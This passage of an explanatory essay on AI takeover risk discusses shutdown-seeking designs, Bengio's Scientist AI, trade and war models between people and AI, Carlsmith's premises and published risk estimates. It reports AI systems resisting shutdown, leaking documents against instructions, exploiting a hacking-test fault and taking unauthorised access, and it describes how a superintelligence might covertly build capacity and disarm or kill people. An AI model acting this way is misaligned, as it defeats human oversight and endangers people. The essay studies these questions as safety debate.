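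Thorstad also thinks a simpler design may be enough. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request might also change its beliefs, because people who urgently ask a system to stop have probably seen a danger. Thornley's proof that agents will interfere with their off-switch assumes that they don't care about the interference itself, but a system that respected people's requests would care. Google DeepMind's shutdown tests support Thorstad, since clear instructions ended the resistance. However, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents after Anthropic had told it not to, which is evidence against his view.

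### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People keep the off switch out of its reach and agree to use it once the agent has done some useful work, so the agent does the work in order to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human values, and that such an agent would act as a tripwire. If it became able to escape its limits, it would probably use that ability to switch itself off, which would do little harm and alert its makers.

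An agent whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to stop instead of the usual reason to stay running. It still has a reason to deal with obstacles, though, because the people who keep it running are now in its way. It might threaten them so that they shut it down, or do something so alarming that they have to. Thornley's requirements rule out an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown as well as one that tries to prevent it. Thorstad drops the rule against causing shutdown, since we might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

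The agent also has to find working easier than reaching the shutdown switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent drawn to a shutdown state will shut down immediately if it can. That would make the design safe but useless, so the makers have to guard the switch well enough to get some work out of the agent. Cullen and colleagues list this proposal among those without experimental support.

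### A predictor without a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The proposal challenges the third step of the argument, that the system will pursue some goal. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Drexler's services model also has no central goal, but its products include agents.

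Bengio and his co-authors suggest using the Scientist AI to speed up research and to guard against harmful actions by AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. For an agent weighing whether to remove an obstacle, this is like a higher risk of discovery, except that the guard stops the attempt before it happens.

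A system without goals has no reason to protect its off-switch, but people could still use it to build an agent that does. The agent could ask the Scientist AI about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal, as in the Oracle argument for the orthogonality thesis. Companies may want to build such agents for the commercial reasons Gwern gave. Keeping the Scientist AI itself free of goals could also be difficult. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Rewarding it for accurate predictions could therefore reward it for causing what it predicts, which its training would have to prevent.

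Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. The paper is a research plan and reports no trained Scientist AI. Even an accurate Scientist AI might miss a danger if it judged each action on its own. For example, the first message on the agents' board in July 2026 only asked for ideas, and a guard could have known to stop it only by foreseeing what more than a thousand other agents would do with it.

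## Whether humanity would be among the obstacles removed

Suppose none of these designs works, and a superintelligence has both a reason to remove obstacles and the ability to do so. It might go around people, disarm them or kill them, depending on which best serves its goal.

A system bypasses people if it reaches its goal without them and leaves them in charge of their own affairs. To do this, it needs little more than the ability to stay out of people's way. A system might bypass people if its goal is small or short-lived, or if it can work where nobody can reach it.

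Disempowering humanity takes far more strength than resisting one team of operators, because the system has to hold out against governments, armies and other AI systems. It is also worth the effort only if people could still interfere with the system's goal in years to come. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover, or soon afterwards if we couldn't keep the environment habitable. He would consider the takeover terrible even if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

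A system that deliberately kills everyone must gain something from their deaths that it couldn't get by leaving them alive and powerless. It must also value that gain more than their lives. And it needs power stations, chip factories and robots that run without human workers, because otherwise killing everyone would cut off its own supplies.

### People as a threat and as a resource

Bostrom's footnote about the pi-calculating machine gives both of the usual reasons for expecting extinction: people could threaten the machine, and they are made of useful matter. Yudkowsky and Soares develop the first reason on the If Anyone Builds It site by imagining what a young superintelligence would do. It hires people who don't know about one another to do small, separate jobs, until it has its own factories and supply chains. It then makes sure that people can never build a rival or interfere with it,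 for instance by setting off nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. It prefers fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has less time to go wrong than one that takes a century.

If the system has those abilities and doesn't care about people, this is a strong argument that it would disempower them, but a weaker argument that it would kill them all. People without weapons, laboratories or large computers would pose little threat, so the system could stop once it had disarmed them. Killing everyone might be the quickest way to disarm them, but a failed attempt would provoke the most resistance.

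The case for extinction therefore relies heavily on resources. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a superintelligence would leave our resources alone because space has so much more. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) notes that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and that a machine collecting all the Sun's light would have to leave a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't give for a purpose he doesn't care about.

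An AI that sought only a few gigawatts of power would have no reason to enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. As evidence that training makes AIs persistent, he cites a 2024 hacking test in which the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training rewards persistence within a task, but it doesn't show that a trained system will seek more energy after the task ends. Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI that avoids effort might build a harder-working one to serve it, in which case the first AI's restraint would offer less protection.

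### Whether people would have anything to sell

A more hopeful reply is that a superintelligence would trade with us. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the faster country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the slower one needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, the faster country works 26 hours and the slower one 50. If the faster country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

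*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses several versions of this hope. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. He allows an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because it might then be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Yudkowsky thinks this exception decides the matter. Comparative advantage assumes that both sides continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of feeding them.

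Mohseni's model shows when trade would be enough to keep people at least as well off as they were before AI existed. In the model, an AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them, and that a tenth is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up that tenth only if it would produce less than 90 per cent as much without their help. If it could produce 95 per cent as much alone, losing a tenth of its resources would outweigh the twentieth of its output that human help adds.

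People might also get their tenth by threatening damage. In the model, an AI that doesn't need people will still leave them a tenth if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it can produce. But the same weapons protect people less as the AI's output grows. If people can destroy 2 units of output, that is a fifth of the total for an AI that produces 10 units, but only a fiftieth for one that produces 100.

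Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. This may be wrong if people keep finding new tasks at which they are useful. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people would also have less reason to harm them. His argument is reasonable for conflicts over labour, since an AI would have no reason to fight over workers it doesn't need. But it could still come into conflict with people over land and sunlight, which are useful to it whether or not it needs workers.

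Legal rights might make trade more secure. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose by fighting. Their proposal excludes the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. The economist Robin Hanson hopes people and machines will accept the same law, under which people could live on income from what they own. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore the courts would need some other reason to keep paying that income.

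### Whether a conflict would end in a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein studies AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. War destroys things both sides want, so a deal should usually be better for both. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. Each side then expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the resources from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

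Goldstein argues that the two usual causes of failed deals, disagreement about who would win and terms that one side can't be trusted to keep, are especially likely between people and AIs. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and winning a war is worth 0.8 of what a deal would divide. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. Such a disagreement is likely because nobody has fought a war like this before, and an AI's chance of victory can't be calculated from its test scores. People who assume that AIs will always be obedient may not realise that they have to bargain.

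Trust is a problem because AIs keep getting stronger. Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 per cent next year. A war this year would settle who controls the resources in both years, and any war would destroy a fifth of their value. If each year's resources are worth 1, fighting now gives people 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year, or 1.28 over both years. If they wait, the AI can offer them everything this year, but next year it need only offer what they could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That adds up to 1.16, so people do better by attacking now. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which an AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight, and its readiness to fight gives people more reason to attack.

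A war between humans and AIs may be hard to limit once it begins. Human enemies sometimes spare cities, stop at a coastline or avoid nuclear weapons, because each side recognizes these limits and expects the other to respect them. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

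His model doesn't apply to a machine far stronger than humanity. He says bargaining theory doesn't explain people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Bargaining therefore protects people least against the kind of system in the original argument. The danger of war he describes belongs mostly to an earlier period, when AIs might win but couldn't be sure of it.

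### A machine that cares a little

If a superintelligence cared about people at all, it would have to give up very little to spare them. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping 8 billion people alive would take about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. All the sunlight that reaches Earth is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that valued our survival at even a billionth of everything it could do with that output would let the sunlight through.

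If a machine cared a little about people, that concern would protect their lives much better than their freedom. Suppose that leaving people with their weapons and laboratories carried a one-in-a-million chance of ruining all the machine's plans. By the machine's own standards, that risk would be more than 2,000 times as bad as losing the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could reduce the risk by disarming people while keeping them alive.

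People also need much more than survival to be as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, the AI's utility is a weighted average of its own output and human welfare, and the weight on human welfare needed to keep people that well off rises with the AI's capability. In the example where people need a tenth of all resources, an AI that they can neither help nor threaten, and that divides the resources as it prefers, does not always leave them that tenth. It does so only if human welfare has a weight of at least 73 per cent when the AI can produce 10 units of output, 96 per cent when it can produce 100, and 99.6 per cent when it can produce 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units used for welfare and output. The upward trend depends on the assumption that the AI always has a use for more resources, and an easily satisfied AI would leave people plenty.

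The system would also have to care about people themselves. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy finds that the best way to do this is to put electrodes in his brain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will make a system care about people in this way. That is among the least certain parts of their case, but even a system that had learned human values from human writing would need to care enough about people's freedom to accept the risk of leaving them powerful.

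### Rival machines and human defences

People would not necessarily be safer if several superintelligences kept one another in check. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with us even though no single human rules the world. If the most capable systems all want power for themselves, people can lose out whether those systems cooperate or compete. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares add that machines that had agreed to share resources would not want to split them further with newcomers, so the group would have the same reason as a single machine to stop people from building another superintelligence.

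Competition can also do damage by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts faster and larger. Even agents that solved our cooperation problems might face harder ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

Humanity may fare better if some of the rival AIs care about people. Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, hopes that such systems will form coalitions to defend against the others. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a podcast listing from July, he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5 per cent. These coalitions would have to overcome a problem that Mohseni describes. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, generous variants survive only where something reliably penalizes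 the selfish ones. Monitors could penalize them, as could developers who retire them or customers who stop using them. People may therefore benefit from competition between AIs while people can still influence which AIs win.

Human defences could also stop an AI before it takes over. Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it. An AI that is good at hacking would still have to beat the security systems of its own time, which other AIs may be running. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. He finds it plausible that AIs will steal money or seize infrastructure, that people will contain the damage, and that governments will then tighten the rules. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and most countries avoid human cloning even though it might be profitable.

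Warnings don't always lead to action. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and agreed it was a problem in the 1980s, but countries still haven't solved it. There may also be few warnings, because an AI that understands what power could do for it probably also understands what would happen if people caught it seeking power. In a fight with people, the AI could copy itself, and biological weapons wouldn't harm it. People would have the advantage that nearly all infrastructure is built for human use.

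Christiano is less confident in these defences. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he predicts that if progress since 2018 continues, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. He expects such systems to be able to hack, run persuasion campaigns, create new weapons and take over robots. In October he told BetaKit there was a real chance that within six to eighteen months there would be AIs that humanity would find very hard to defeat in an open fight. The attack on Hugging Face supports only part of this forecast about how fast abilities will grow, since the agents met little resistance there.

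### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, when the best language models were far weaker than today's, Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He had in mind AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and everything has to happen by 2070. Multiplying them gives

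0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. The last column of the table shows what the result would be if that premise alone were certain.

| Premise | Probability | Result if certain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 7.9 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek unintended power than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 12.8 |
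| Some systems in use seek such power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 7.9 |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 5.4 |

The third and fifth premises matter most because Carlsmith gave them the lowest probabilities. If people were good at containing a trillion-dollar disaster, and the fifth were therefore 0.1 instead of 0.4, the result would fall to 1.3 per cent. Thorstad's doubt that AIs would pursue power that far is mainly a reason to lower the third, fourth and fifth. The first two have become more likely since 2021, because companies now build and run agents that can plan for days. If we treat both as certain and change nothing else, the result is about 10 per cent. Raising the third and fifth to 0.8 as well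 brings it to about 40 per cent.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had already found that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

Long chains like this can also mislead, because someone reluctant to put any premise above 0.9 will get a lower probability just by adding more premises. Six premises at 0.9 come to only 53 per cent. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three premises, at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which again gave about 5 per cent. He warned that he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is weak support. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a power-seeking AI out of curiosity, so he treated the product as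 a lower bound.

### Estimates of takeover in 2026

Christiano gave a much higher figure in November 2026, but only for a case in which people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He said the chance of a takeover would then be "something like a coin flip". He hopes it will be much lower because he doesn't expect development to be that reckless, though he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic government action. He also said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, but gave no number.

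Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the OpenAI board member's lower estimates from September. It also reports that he has become more worried, partly because he now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate from December 2024. These figures are for different events, so they shouldn't be averaged.

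| Who and when | Event | Probability (per cent) | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | More than 10 | By 2070 |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI | 10–20 | Within thirty years |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4 | Within one year |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 15 | Within three years |
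| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50 | If people build AI as fast and easily as possible |

Many other researchers take the risk seriously. The Debrief cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of leading AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These surveys measure how common the worry is among experts, but not how accurate their estimates are, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects on society.

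The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which they say people can limit. They also argue that a machine that took orders as literally as the paperclip maximizer does would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good reply to the story of a machine that obeys a foolish programmer's order, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well until it is powerful, or one that takes access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

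Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk, because nobody has a sound method for producing them. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and engineers can estimate the risk that a bridge will fail from measurements of its steel and a well-tested theory of loads. For superintelligence, there are no past cases to count and no tested theory that connects training methods to takeovers. Christiano agrees that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to turn to, and says that any figure expresses somebody's subjective opinion.

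We also can't easily tell whose judgement is best. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, we can count how many were wet. But if no takeover happens by 2029, that is consistent with estimates of both 4 and 50 per cent, and if one does happen, people may not survive to compare the forecasts. The forecasters aren't a random sample either. Carlsmith acknowledged that he mostly discussed these questions with friends and colleagues who were already worried. According to Infobae, Gizmodo commented that urgency helps some AI safety organizations raise money, but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

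Some judgements are still more reasonable than others, and people have to rely on judgement when they can't measure the risk. Putting a number on each premise also makes it easier to see where people disagree. If one person puts the overall risk at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent, they may agree that companies will build dangerous agents and differ only over whether anyone could stop them.
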